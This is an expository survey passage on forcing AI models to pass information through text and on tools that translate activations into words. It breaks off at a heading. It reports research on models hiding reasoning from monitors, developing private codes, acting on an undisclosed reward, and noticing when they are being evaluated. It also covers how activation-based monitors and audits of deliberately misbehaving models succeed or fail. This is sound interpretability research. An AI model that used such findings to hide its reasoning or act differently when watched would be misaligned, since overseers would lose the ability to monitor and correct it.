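A car needs its camera, but a system that handles only text can pass all its information through a written summary. In *Textual Belief States for World Models*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) worked out what we can infer about such a summary from accurate predictions.

The setting is a text-based game in which the player sees only the current room. Let h be everything the player has seen and done so far, and a the next action. The model writes a text s that summarizes h, then predicts o, what the player will see next. In a strict design, the model predicts o from s and a alone, though in practice it first updates s to include the effect of a. In a leaky design, it can also consult h.

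Suppose a strict model's predictions are as good as anyone could make from the full history. Then the text must contain everything in the history that matters for the next observation:

p(o | h, a) = p(o | s, a)

Suppose two histories differ only in whether the player put a key in a drawer. If the model writes the same text for both, it has to make the same prediction about what the player will see when they open the drawer, and that prediction will be wrong for one of them. So a model that predicts correctly for both histories must have written different texts.

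This argument fails completely in a leaky design. The model could write "nice weather today" every time and still predict perfectly from the history, and nobody could tell from its accuracy that the text contained no information about the game. The driving model that planned equally well with a contradictory decision in its reasoning was close to this extreme.

The argument for strict designs works only if the model always writes the same text for the same history. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time after one history and 30% of the time after another. A model could write "door open" with those same frequencies and then predict whatever it had written. Its predictions would have the right odds, but a reader couldn't tell from the text "door open" whether the real chance was 70% or 30%. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by always taking the model's most likely wording.

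The argument also doesn't show whether people can understand the text, because a private code would satisfy the equation as well as plain English would.

### Text and vectors under the same restriction

Gao and colleagues trained language models of three sizes on records of two sets of games. In TextWorld, the player finds ingredients and follows recipes in a house of up to 12 rooms. ScienceWorld has 30 types of simple science task. Because gradients don't pass through words, the researchers used reinforcement learning. For each history, the model wrote several summaries, then several updates of each summary, then several predictions from each update. A summary's reward depended on the average score of the predictions that followed from it.

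The experiment compared four designs: one that predicts from the full history without writing a summary, one with a leaky text, one with a strict text, and one that replaces the strict text with vectors. The table shows how well each design predicted the observations that depend on the most facts. A score of 1 means the prediction contained every correct fact and no wrong ones.

| Game and model size | Full history, no summary | Text plus history | Text only | Vectors only |
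|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.413 | 0.402 | 0.397 | 0.391 |
| TextWorld, 4 billion | 0.634 | 0.633 | 0.614 | 0.503 |
| TextWorld, 32 billion | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.706 | 0.547 |
| ScienceWorld, 0.5 billion | 0.197 | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.130 |
| ScienceWorld, 4 billion | 0.562 | 0.356 | 0.728 | 0.309 |
| ScienceWorld, 32 billion | 0.565 | 0.561 | 0.775 | 0.487 |

Restricting the model to its text barely lowered scores on TextWorld and raised them a lot on ScienceWorld with the two larger models. Text did better than vectors in every row. Across all the researchers' comparisons, including those with easier observations and predictions up to nine steps ahead, vectors never scored higher than text and tied with it once.

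This is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of storage in this setting, but the "text" was a list of facts in a fixed format rather than ordinary English, with a vocabulary taken from the game's own software. An entry might record that the relation "in" holds between "key" and "drawer". The vectors came with no such vocabulary, and the researchers scored predictions by extracting the same sort of facts. They also trained the vectors with a different method and gave them a fixed size, whereas the text could grow with the amount to record. The advantage could come from any of these differences. Gao and colleagues say that their method doesn't need a fixed vocabulary, but their main experiments used one.

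They also checked the summaries against the game's hidden records to see how many of the relevant facts each one contained. For the 4-billion-parameter model on the hardest ScienceWorld cases, strict summaries scored 0.574 and leaky ones 0.365. The leaky summaries were less informative, but they were far from empty, which in theory they could have been. Even the best strict summaries left out or misstated many of the facts. The largest model scored 0.531 for its summaries on the hardest TextWorld cases but 0.706 for its predictions, so it probably filled some of the gaps from its general knowledge of the game.

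A model that can pass information only through text has to put the information there, but developers still have to train it to write in a form people can use. When the researchers rewarded the 4-billion-parameter model only for accurate predictions, it predicted the next TextWorld observation about as well as any other version (0.733), but most of its summaries broke the required format. Penalizing broken formats lowered the score to 0.685. The score recovered when the researchers also rewarded summaries whose facts were consistent with the predictions.

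### Numbers that carry more than their labels

A bottleneck can also let information through under a misleading name. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happens in concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. One part of such a model scores named concepts, and the other makes a prediction from those scores. For example, a doctor might see that a model diagnosed Parkinson's disease because of a high score for "increased tremors".

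The scores are usually probabilities, such as 0.83, instead of yes or no. Mahinpei and colleagues showed what can go wrong by building a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Its only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and they removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The correct answer for both concepts was therefore always no, which doesn't distinguish odd digits from even ones. A classifier should have been right 50% of the time, but this one was right 69% of the time.

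This is because the score for "is a 4" depends on how similar a digit is to a 4, and a 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does. The second part of the model learned to use these small differences in score. The first part passed on this extra information even though the researchers had trained it separately from the final task, so nothing in its training rewarded doing so.

This is called leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

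leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the label, c is the list of yes-or-no answers, ĉ is the list of probabilities, and H is the remaining uncertainty about the label in bits. In the digit example, the yes-or-no answers leave one full bit of uncertainty. A classifier that is right 69% of the time leaves at most about 0.89 bits, so at least 0.1 bits per digit leaked through the probabilities.

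Leakage gets worse when an important concept is missing. In another experiment, the correct label depended on three independent concepts, but the model had scores for only two. A classifier given the true yes-or-no answers for those two reached 0.875 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The model reached 0.999 because its scores for those two also encoded the third. A reader would have attributed the third concept's influence to the other two.

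*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leaked information about the label from leaked information about other concepts, and it treats yes-or-no answers as the solution to both. By the formula above this is true, since yes-or-no answers include no probabilities that could carry extra information. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount about a picture. Twenty such answers have over a million possible combinations, and a network can learn to use a combination as a code regardless of what the individual answers mean.

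Like a list of yes-or-no answers, a description in words gives the interpreter "near" or "left of" with no decimals attached, so the kind of leakage in the digit example can't occur. But a choice between two equally accurate sentences can still carry a signal, as it did when one network got more information from "Mike has a hat" than people did. This is unlikely when the sentences are short and the interpreter is fixed and learned from ordinary captions. There is more room for it when the text is longer and when the networks that write and read it are trained together more.

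### What a strict bottleneck costs

If words leave something out, basing every decision only on words should sometimes reduce accuracy. Mu and colleagues tested whether the 2017 picture classifier needs its sentence. They trained a network to represent pictures as vectors from which a second network could predict people's descriptions. After training, they discarded the second network and classified new pictures by comparing vectors. The descriptions shaped the vectors during training, but the finished system does not read or write any text.

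They compared this with the 2017 method and with a learner that had no language. In the bird task, the learner sees one photograph of each of five species and has to sort new photographs by species.

| Method | Shapes, % correct | Birds, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| No language | 60.59 | 57.97 |
| 2017 method, with a stored sentence | 66.60 | 53.96 |
| Vectors shaped by language | 67.29 | 61.24 |

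On the shapes, the scores of the two methods that use language are too close to separate, since each has a margin of error of about one point. On the birds, the learner that stored a sentence scored four points below the learner without language and seven points below the one with language-shaped vectors. Training used only 20 captions per species, and the resulting descriptions sometimes got a bird's features wrong. More captions helped, but the 2017 method needed a great many just to approach the score of the learner without language.

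In their original experiment, Andreas and colleagues compared their method with a similar model that learned to write descriptions during training but didn't use them afterwards. That model scored six points lower on the test pictures. Mu and colleagues think it did badly because it used separate networks for the example pictures and the new picture, and only the first learned from the descriptions. When they used one network for both, the gap disappeared. For pictures, then, most of the benefit of language seems to come from training with it, and storing the result as a sentence adds little or nothing to accuracy.

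The same may not be true of text editing, which Mu and colleagues didn't test. The 2017 method had a much bigger lead there, and editing tasks suit language unusually well. A rule like "replace every o with u n" describes the edit completely, while "a small brown bird with a pointed beak" fits many species.

Control is harder to put into words than classification. Srivastava and colleagues' maze agent never reached the goal in time using only its rules. The rules covered red and blue squares, but at most other squares the right move depends on the layout of that particular maze. Someone could write directions for each of the 49 squares, but they would be long and useless in the next maze. The rules aren't the only reason the agent failed, since a language model was carrying them out, and the researchers note that such models can be bad at planning far ahead.

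Some skills are hard to describe even at greater length, such as a driver's reflexes and fine control of the car, which Srivastava and colleagues mention. Engineers can leave such skills to a separate controller, as in the same team's robot. Its learned rule specifies which part of a paper bag to grasp, and a controller trained on 50 demonstrations determines how to move the arm there. The controller outputs a series of positions, angles and gripper settings, seven numbers at a time. The rule can be written in English because it refers to things like the left side of a bag, but English has no words for the exact path of a wrist. Descriptions work best for choices between named things, and less well for amounts, timing and long lists of exceptions.

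### Summaries of students

Education seems well suited to a strict design, because teachers already describe what students know in words. In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025), one language model reads a student's answers to a set of questions and writes a summary of what the student understands. A second model gets only this summary and a new question, and predicts whether the student will answer correctly.

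This is very close to the 2017 design. Each student is a task, the past answers are the examples, the summary is the description, and the second model is the interpreter. The second model receives only the summary about each student, so a teacher can read everything about that student that could affect the prediction.

Berthon and van der Schaar compared a language model's predictions from the summary with its predictions from the full list of answers. They did this for simulated students doing arithmetic and for real students from Eedi, a mathematics platform.

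| Language model | Simulated: all answers, % correct | Simulated: summary only | Eedi: all answers, % correct | Eedi: summary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64 | 65 | 65 | 58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63 | 79 | 58 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 80 | 66 | 66 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 87 | 71 | 68 |

The bottleneck often lowered accuracy by only a few points, and it made Gemma 3 much better on the simulated students. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so writing a summary may have given Gemma a chance to work out what the answers meant. Longer summaries reduced the loss of accuracy.

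The real students in the Eedi data answered about 68% of their questions correctly, so a program that always predicted a correct answer would do about as well as GPT-5 with a summary. This makes the accuracy results on Eedi less impressive, because there was little accuracy for the bottleneck to lose. The results were more encouraging when Berthon and van der Schaar trained the second model. The system then ranked first among 15 methods on Eedi at telling which answers were more likely to be correct, and third on a translated Chinese dataset. The other 14 methods on Eedi represent students with numbers.

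The researchers had created each simulated student's strengths and mistakes themselves, so they could also give GPT-4o a perfect summary of each student. Its predictions were then 98% accurate, compared with 80% when it relied on a summary it had written. At least four fifths of the errors it made with its own summaries therefore came from writing the summary rather than using it.

One simulated student could add, subtract and multiply but not divide, and also made mistakes whenever a problem involved a 6 or a negative number. NeuralCDM, one of the number-based models in the comparison, gave the student scores of 0.59 for addition, 0.53 for subtraction, 0.76 for multiplication and 0.23 for division. The written summary identified the trouble with division, negative results and multiplying by "6 or 7". It also wrongly listed subtraction as a weakness, presumably because of the negative numbers.

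The two reports differ in completeness as well as detail. NeuralCDM predicts from a longer vector for each student, and the four scores are only derived from it, so a teacher can't tell what else in the vector affects the predictions. The written summary contains a mistake, but the second model works from that same text, and the teacher can correct the mistake.

### Captions in place of pictures

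Pictures are a harder test, because captions leave out so much of what a picture contains. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model writes several captions for each picture, and a program removes class names, such as "cardinal", so that the captions don't contain the answer. A separate text classifier then has to identify the class from the captions alone.

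The table compares its accuracy with that of HybridCBM, a concept bottleneck model that uses image features.

| Dataset | Captions only, % correct | HybridCBM, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of animal and vehicle) | 96.42 | 97.93 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 81.14 | 86.22 |
| Bird species | 76.92 | 84.25 |
| Dishes of food | 93.68 | 92.62 |
| Flower species | 84.23 | 99.23 |
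| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 73.90 | 83.67 |

The loss in accuracy ranges from nothing for food to 15 points for flowers. Part of the difference may come from the use of different image networks. Still, the pattern makes sense, because the ingredients of a dish have names, while related flowers may differ in ways that few captions mention. Some older concept models that use image features did worse than the caption-based classifier on most of these datasets, so a text-only classifier can be competitive.

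Some designs keep the text but also give the classifier the picture. Cagliyan and colleagues cite one that scored 80.99% on the birds, about four points higher than captions alone, but 67.83% on ImageNet, about six points lower. In such a system, as in the driving models, the answer might not depend on the explanation.

Cagliyan and colleagues tested whether their classifier responds to the content of the captions. They took the 20 classes it got wrong most often and added a typical phrase for the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds and by 12 to 13 points on two other datasets, which shows that editing the text changes the result. But they had selected those phrases because the classifier responded strongly to them, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

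The researchers describe the system as "leakage-free" by construction, and the classifier never gets any image data. But a caption describes one picture, whereas a learned description in the 2017 sense states the rule for a whole class. A person can read that a bird has a bright red chest and black wings, and know that the classifier had no other information about the bird. What the classifier has learned about how species differ is still in its weights. To extract it, the researchers had to mask phrases one at a time, measure how much each one mattered, and group the important ones into a list for each species.

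## How much can people learn from the vectors themselves?

The case for storing what a model learns in words gets weaker as tools for turning vectors into labels, pictures or sentences improve. If a tool could translate any vector into an accurate sentence, there would be little reason to make the model work from a sentence.

Researchers designed most of these tools for activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes while processing an input. A language model computes one list for each token at every layer. Unlike an activation, a task vector stays the same across inputs, but neither comes with labels.

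### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that checks an activation for one piece of information. Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model internally distinguishes questions from other sentences. They collect activations h from thousands of sentences, label the questions, and look for weights v that make σ(v · h) close to 1 for questions and close to 0 for the rest. (This is the formula of the 2017 task-vector classifier, with an activation in place of the picture.) If the probe works on new sentences, the activation contains the information, but that information may not affect what the model does. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information. For example, in the robots that reached for the tomato sauce, a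 probe could detect that the instruction had named the barbecue sauce. A probe also detects only the information that researchers thought to look for.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a question. It learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, each a vector of the same length as the activation, and approximates every activation as a sum

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

in which nearly all the amounts a₁, a₂, a₃ are zero. A person or a language model then looks at the inputs for which a direction is most active and gives it a name, such as "Texas". By mid-2024, this worked on models with billions of parameters. But training rewards only accurate reconstruction from a few directions, as Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out, so nothing guarantees that the directions will make sense to people. A name can also fit something that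 merely tends to occur along with what the direction does. The survey's list of known problems includes directions that never become active, duplicates, and directions that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

Even a model's individual neurons can help detect harmful text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

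The best way to check a label is to change the activation and see how the output changes. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A direction labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that direction with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of test as changing a word in a description, but it takes much more work because the researchers had to train a second network to imitate the first and then analyse each prompt by hand.

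### Translating a private code

Names for directions are still a long way from a sentence about what a network is doing. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, translated whole vectors into English phrases. (Andreas and Klein also worked on *Learning with Latent Language* that year.)

In one of their games, two cars that can't see each other have to cross the same junction. At every step, each car sends the other a vector, and training has shaped these vectors only to earn more reward. The cars might be reporting their exact positions, or only announcing when they enter and leave the junction. Both strategies prevent crashes, so we can't tell from the cars' success which one they use.

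Translation software normally learns from texts that exist in both languages, but nobody speaks both English and "neuralese", as the paper calls the cars' code. Andreas, Dragan and Klein therefore treated two messages as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. For a vector z, they used the agent's policy to work out how likely it is to send z in each situation s. Bayes' rule then gives p(s | z), the probability of each situation once the listener has received z. They did the same for common English phrases, using records of people playing the game. The best translation is the phrase w with the smallest value of

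Σₛ p(s | z) log [p(s | z) / p(s | w)]

averaged over the situations the listener might be in. The value is zero if both messages produce identical beliefs.

In an example with invented numbers, a car that sends z is entering the junction 80% of the time and waiting the other 20%. People who say "I'm going" are entering 70% of the time, and people who say "you go" are entering 20% of the time. The formula gives about 0.03 for "I'm going" and 0.83 for "you go", so "I'm going" is the better translation because its value is lower.

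Judging a translation instead by what it makes the listener do can mislead, as a small example shows. One language has a word for each of three shapes, and the other can only distinguish "few" sides from "many". The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of the speaker's shape. The hexagon is large, the other many-sided shape is small, and the shape with few sides is large. "Many" is the more accurate translation of "hexagon", but it leaves the listener unsure which lever to pull. "Few" earns more reward because it makes the listener pull the right lever, but it gives someone who wants to understand the speaker a false idea of the shape.

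Andreas, Dragan and Klein proved that choosing translations by belief loses only a limited amount of reward. If the formula averages D, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the listener takes the best action given its beliefs, then replacing the original message with its translation lowers the reward by at most √(2D), which is about 0.24 when D is 0.03. In their experiments, the method also worked better than a more conventional one, both for letting agents cooperate across languages and for predicting the speaker's situation.

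The method needs people who have played the same game, and it can choose only from the phrases they used. If the cars' code distinguishes something that people never mention, the method still picks the nearest phrase, although a large D would show that the translation is poor.

### Putting a plan into words

*Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) presents Somniloquy, a system that translates an agent's plans into English before the agent acts. Somniloquy adds a translator to Dreamer, a reinforcement learner that turns its observations into vectors and plans by predicting how those vectors will change. The translator takes the predicted vectors for the next 16 steps and describes what the agent will do and what it predicts will happen. For example, a translation might show that a household robot plans to carry red wine across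 a new carpet.

The translator learns from a program called a narrator, which has access to the true state of the simulation and describes what happened over each stretch of training. To test the translator, the researchers had it describe a plan, let the agent carry out the plan, and compared the description with the narrator's account of what happened. The match was consistently close in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It was also good in a simulated kitchen, though lower and more variable during training.

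This comparison checks the description against the world rather than the plan. Suppose the agent wrongly expects to find a cup behind a door and plans to pick it up. An accurate translation would mention the cup and score lower than one that misreported the plan by leaving out the cup. Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that they can't tell the agent's errors from the translator's. The narrator's vocabulary also limits what the translator can express. If the narrator has no word for letters, the translation can't say that the robot is about to throw one away.

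The translations can also influence the agent. When the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching states whose translation contained a goal such as "go to the red key", it learned four such goals just as well as agents that got the true reward. In ordinary use, though, the agent acts on its vectors, so a wrong translation wouldn't change what it does.

### How natural language autoencoders work

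A natural language autoencoder describes activations in words without a narrator or labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built it at Anthropic from two copies of the language model they wanted to study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy, the verbalizer, takes an activation in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, estimates the original activation from those passages, without receiving the activation or the text that the model was processing.

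Training repeats these steps:

1. The original model processes ordinary text, and the researchers collect activations from one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation.
3. The reconstructor turns each explanation z back into a vector, and the error is the squared distance between this vector and the original, ‖h − AR(z)‖².
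4. Gradient descent adjusts the reconstructor to make the error smaller.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the explanations that led to small errors.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error if the reconstructor always guessed the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. A score of 0.7 means the error is 30% as large as the error from guessing the mean.

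This objective doesn't require readable text. The two networks train together, passing text between them, and are rewarded only for the result. Lee and colleagues' translators were trained this way, and their English deteriorated. In some of Anthropic's early runs, the text also became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The team now first trains both networks on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which is told to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. This preparation alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. During that further training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its style after the preparation. The readability therefore comes from imitating readable text, as it did in 2017.

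The researchers checked for a private code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their passages and translating them into French, which changed the form but kept the meaning. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, and the gap didn't grow during training. Rewriting the explanations to make them coherent, or shortening them to two or three sentences, made the reconstruction worse by a larger amount, but both changes also removed information. However, the writing got steadily worse during training.

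### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

To test whether the explanations describe something the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation of the model's activation at the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second, mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, then added the difference between the vectors to that activation. One of the second lines the model then wrote was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

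The edit worked about half the time. Other attempts produced lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the vector from the edited explanation didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently changed the rhyme in the smaller Haiku 3.5 at a different layer. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, or that it may be spread across several tokens.

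A second experiment is more convincing, because adding a "mouse" vector might just make the word "mouse" more likely. Opus 4.6's instructions offered a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting vector difference to the activation, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Neither word names a number, so the edit must have changed something that comes before the model's choice of number. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

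The explanations also helped with real problems. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated only the question into English. A probe would have helped only if someone had already suspected that the model was guessing users' native languages.

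In a more controlled test, an AI auditor had to work out the hidden motive of a model that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that auditors with the tool succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while auditors with other interpretability tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. Most audits failed even with the tool, though it clearly improved the success rate.

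Many specific statements in the explanations are false. One explanation for the couplet included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. Statements about general themes are more often correct than names or quotations, and statements that recur at several tokens are more reliable than those that appear once. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the explanations and check anything important with another method.

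Reading for themes also requires reading a lot of text. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover more than about ten thousand tokens of a conversation. Covering that many would produce five million tokens of explanation. A person who reads the 18,282-token playbook in an hour would need more than 270 hours to read them all.

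### A good score with false details

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested how much the reconstruction depends on each claim in an explanation. The test changes one claim to a false alternative and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets. For example, if an explanation mentions a letter to a mayor, the test could change "mayor" to "bishop". If the reconstruction gets no worse, training can't have rewarded the verbalizer for getting that word right.

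Dingeto applied the test to 1,517 claims by a published verbalizer for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. The verbalizer's explanations scored 0.84 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the specific claims, with a range of 1.6% to 4.2% depending on how large a difference counted.

The test misses some claims that matter. A version of it detected a topic that the activation was known to contain only 28% of the time. If the test misses specific claims equally often, the real figure is closer to 7% or 8%, which is still low. The figure seems to be low mainly because the details aren't in the activation. A probe was only about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject. The verbalizer produces detailed text anyway, perhaps because it was trained on detailed summaries.

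In a second set of experiments, Dingeto trained small networks on stories made from a template, so the correct content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code, in which the verbalizer wrote false words and the reconstructor relied on them. With a reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output, the share of these false words that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect.

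Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own explanations, and artificial stories may make the codes more likely. But paraphrasing an explanation can fail to reveal this sort of code, because a paraphrase of "a punk is sitting on a rock" would probably still contain "punk", and so might a French translation. A second, independent reconstructor is a better test.

Dingeto's remedy is to train the model being studied so that simple probes can always read certain content from its activations. After this training, a probe on a language model with 160 million parameters scored a true claim above a false one about 96% of the time, up from 82%. The verbalizer also improved, but fewer than half of the words it reported were correct, so its fluent text was still less reliable than the probe. The remedy covers only content that developers choose in advance, and Dingeto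 notes that a model can store something without acting on it.

### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object to the reconstruction test itself. They imagine an explanation that says an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the list of words is enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector, someone could delete the part about softening bad news, or replace it with a false purpose whose wording points to the same region, without changing the score. The test therefore shows that an explanation identifies an activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does.

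They accept that the experiments with rhymes and rewards show more than this, because the researchers changed the model and watched what it did. But they argue that such checks are hardest where people most want to use the tool. In Anthropic's tests, for example, explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected an evaluation on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, and on less than 1% of real conversations. The figure also fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. This shows that something in the activations differs between tests and real use. It could be a belief about being tested, or just a record that the prompt looks artificial.

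I think this objection is right about the score but weaker against the method as a whole. An auditor can treat an explanation as a guess and test it, as with the faulty Russian training data. The problem comes when someone accepts an explanation as true without testing it.

Another worry is that a verbalizer might do well by guessing the text the model was processing, without needing the activation's deeper content. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this "text inversion" and tests verbalizers on models retrained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The explanations named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, even though the verbalizers had never trained on those versions of the models. Lucky guesses from the hints could account for some of this, but the word can't have been copied from the text. In a similar experiment, *Verbalizing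 Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the retrained model's and translated the difference into words, which recovered the secret word for most of the models.

### More training doesn't always help

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the explanations reveal things that a model can't readily report. They gave Qwen3-8B texts and asked it for the author's age group or native language, or for the period of a book. With almost every phrasing of the question, the model answered more accurately from explanations of its own activations than from the text itself. So the activations contained useful information that ordinary questioning didn't bring out. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did well on these tasks from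 the text alone, so explanations have less to add there.

They also improved the verbalizer by giving it activations from many layers and from earlier in the text, and by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. This made the claims they could check substantially more accurate. They added the accuracy reward only at the end of training, because using it for longer made the explanations vague and full of hedges.

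All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, two fell even though reconstruction kept improving. One measured how often the explanations mentioned a sensible method for a mathematics problem, and the other how well they revealed a book's period. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer has limited space and gradually fills it with whatever most helps reconstruction, which isn't always what an auditor wants to know.

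One test required judging whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which depends on what the model would have done without the hint. Neither longer training nor the improved design helped much on this test. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the plain transcript for predicting whether changing a prompt would change the model's behaviour. Such predictions matter a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on a model, but the information needed to make them may not be in the activations.

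Interest in these tools has grown as models do more reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work, towards research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be its main defence.

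### How long a model can compute without readable text

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a way to measure how much hidden reasoning a model could do. They break a network's calculation into simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and mark the points where the result is readable. The opaque serial depth is the number of operations on the longest path from one readable point to the next. Operations that can happen at the same time count only once, because the aim is to measure how many reasoning steps could build on each other.

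The smallest example is a network with one input, two layers of four units and one output. Each unit in the first layer takes two steps, one to multiply the input by a weight and one to set the result to zero if it is negative. Each unit in the second layer takes four steps. It multiplies its four inputs by weights (one step), adds the results in pairs and then adds the two sums (two steps), and sets the result to zero if it is negative (one step). The output takes three steps, one for multiplication and two for addition. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps.

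In Google's Gemma 3 27B, the calculation between one token and the next is at most 11,662 steps deep. The true depth may be lower, since there may be a shorter way to do the same calculation. The upper bound grows by only 20 steps each time the text doubles in length. A model of this type has to write down part of any chain of reasoning that is longer than the bound.

Other designs don't have this limit. If a model feeds its own vectors back in instead of writing tokens, the depth grows with every step. If it keeps vectors in a lasting memory, the depth has no limit, because any amount of earlier calculation could have produced them. A learned task vector that an agent carries from one task to the next is one such memory. An advantage of written playbooks like those in *Agentic Context Engineering* is that everything an agent carries forward passes through text.

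The measure depends on what counts as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to the user. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text, and considering whether training has pushed the text towards or away from human writing. A small depth limits how many unreadable steps can happen in a row, but it doesn't make those steps understandable.

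### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, a Google model, fills a block of text with random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly until it settles, rather than writing from left to right. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) calculates the model's depth with and without the assumption that people can read what passes between revisions, and the two results differ by a large amount.

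| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, which writes one token at a time | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the intermediate states are readable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 |

The last figure is 28.6 times the first. It assumes the maximum of 48 revisions, while the model usually needs 12 to 16.

The vectors are fairly easy to read because each is an average of the vectors for all the words in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model gives each word at that position. Engels and colleagues removed the differences in probability between all words below 3%, so that only the likelier words could carry information. The model did just as well on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85% of these likelier words were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one, or words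 with similar meanings.

The finished text can still leave out a step that mattered. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the next numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold", so the 3 was visible only in the intermediate text. In standard tests of how much a monitor can learn from a model's text, DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4. Engels and colleagues warn that these results depend on this model's design and training, and that a lot of training for reward could make such vectors much harder to read.

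### Text written afterwards and text the decision must use

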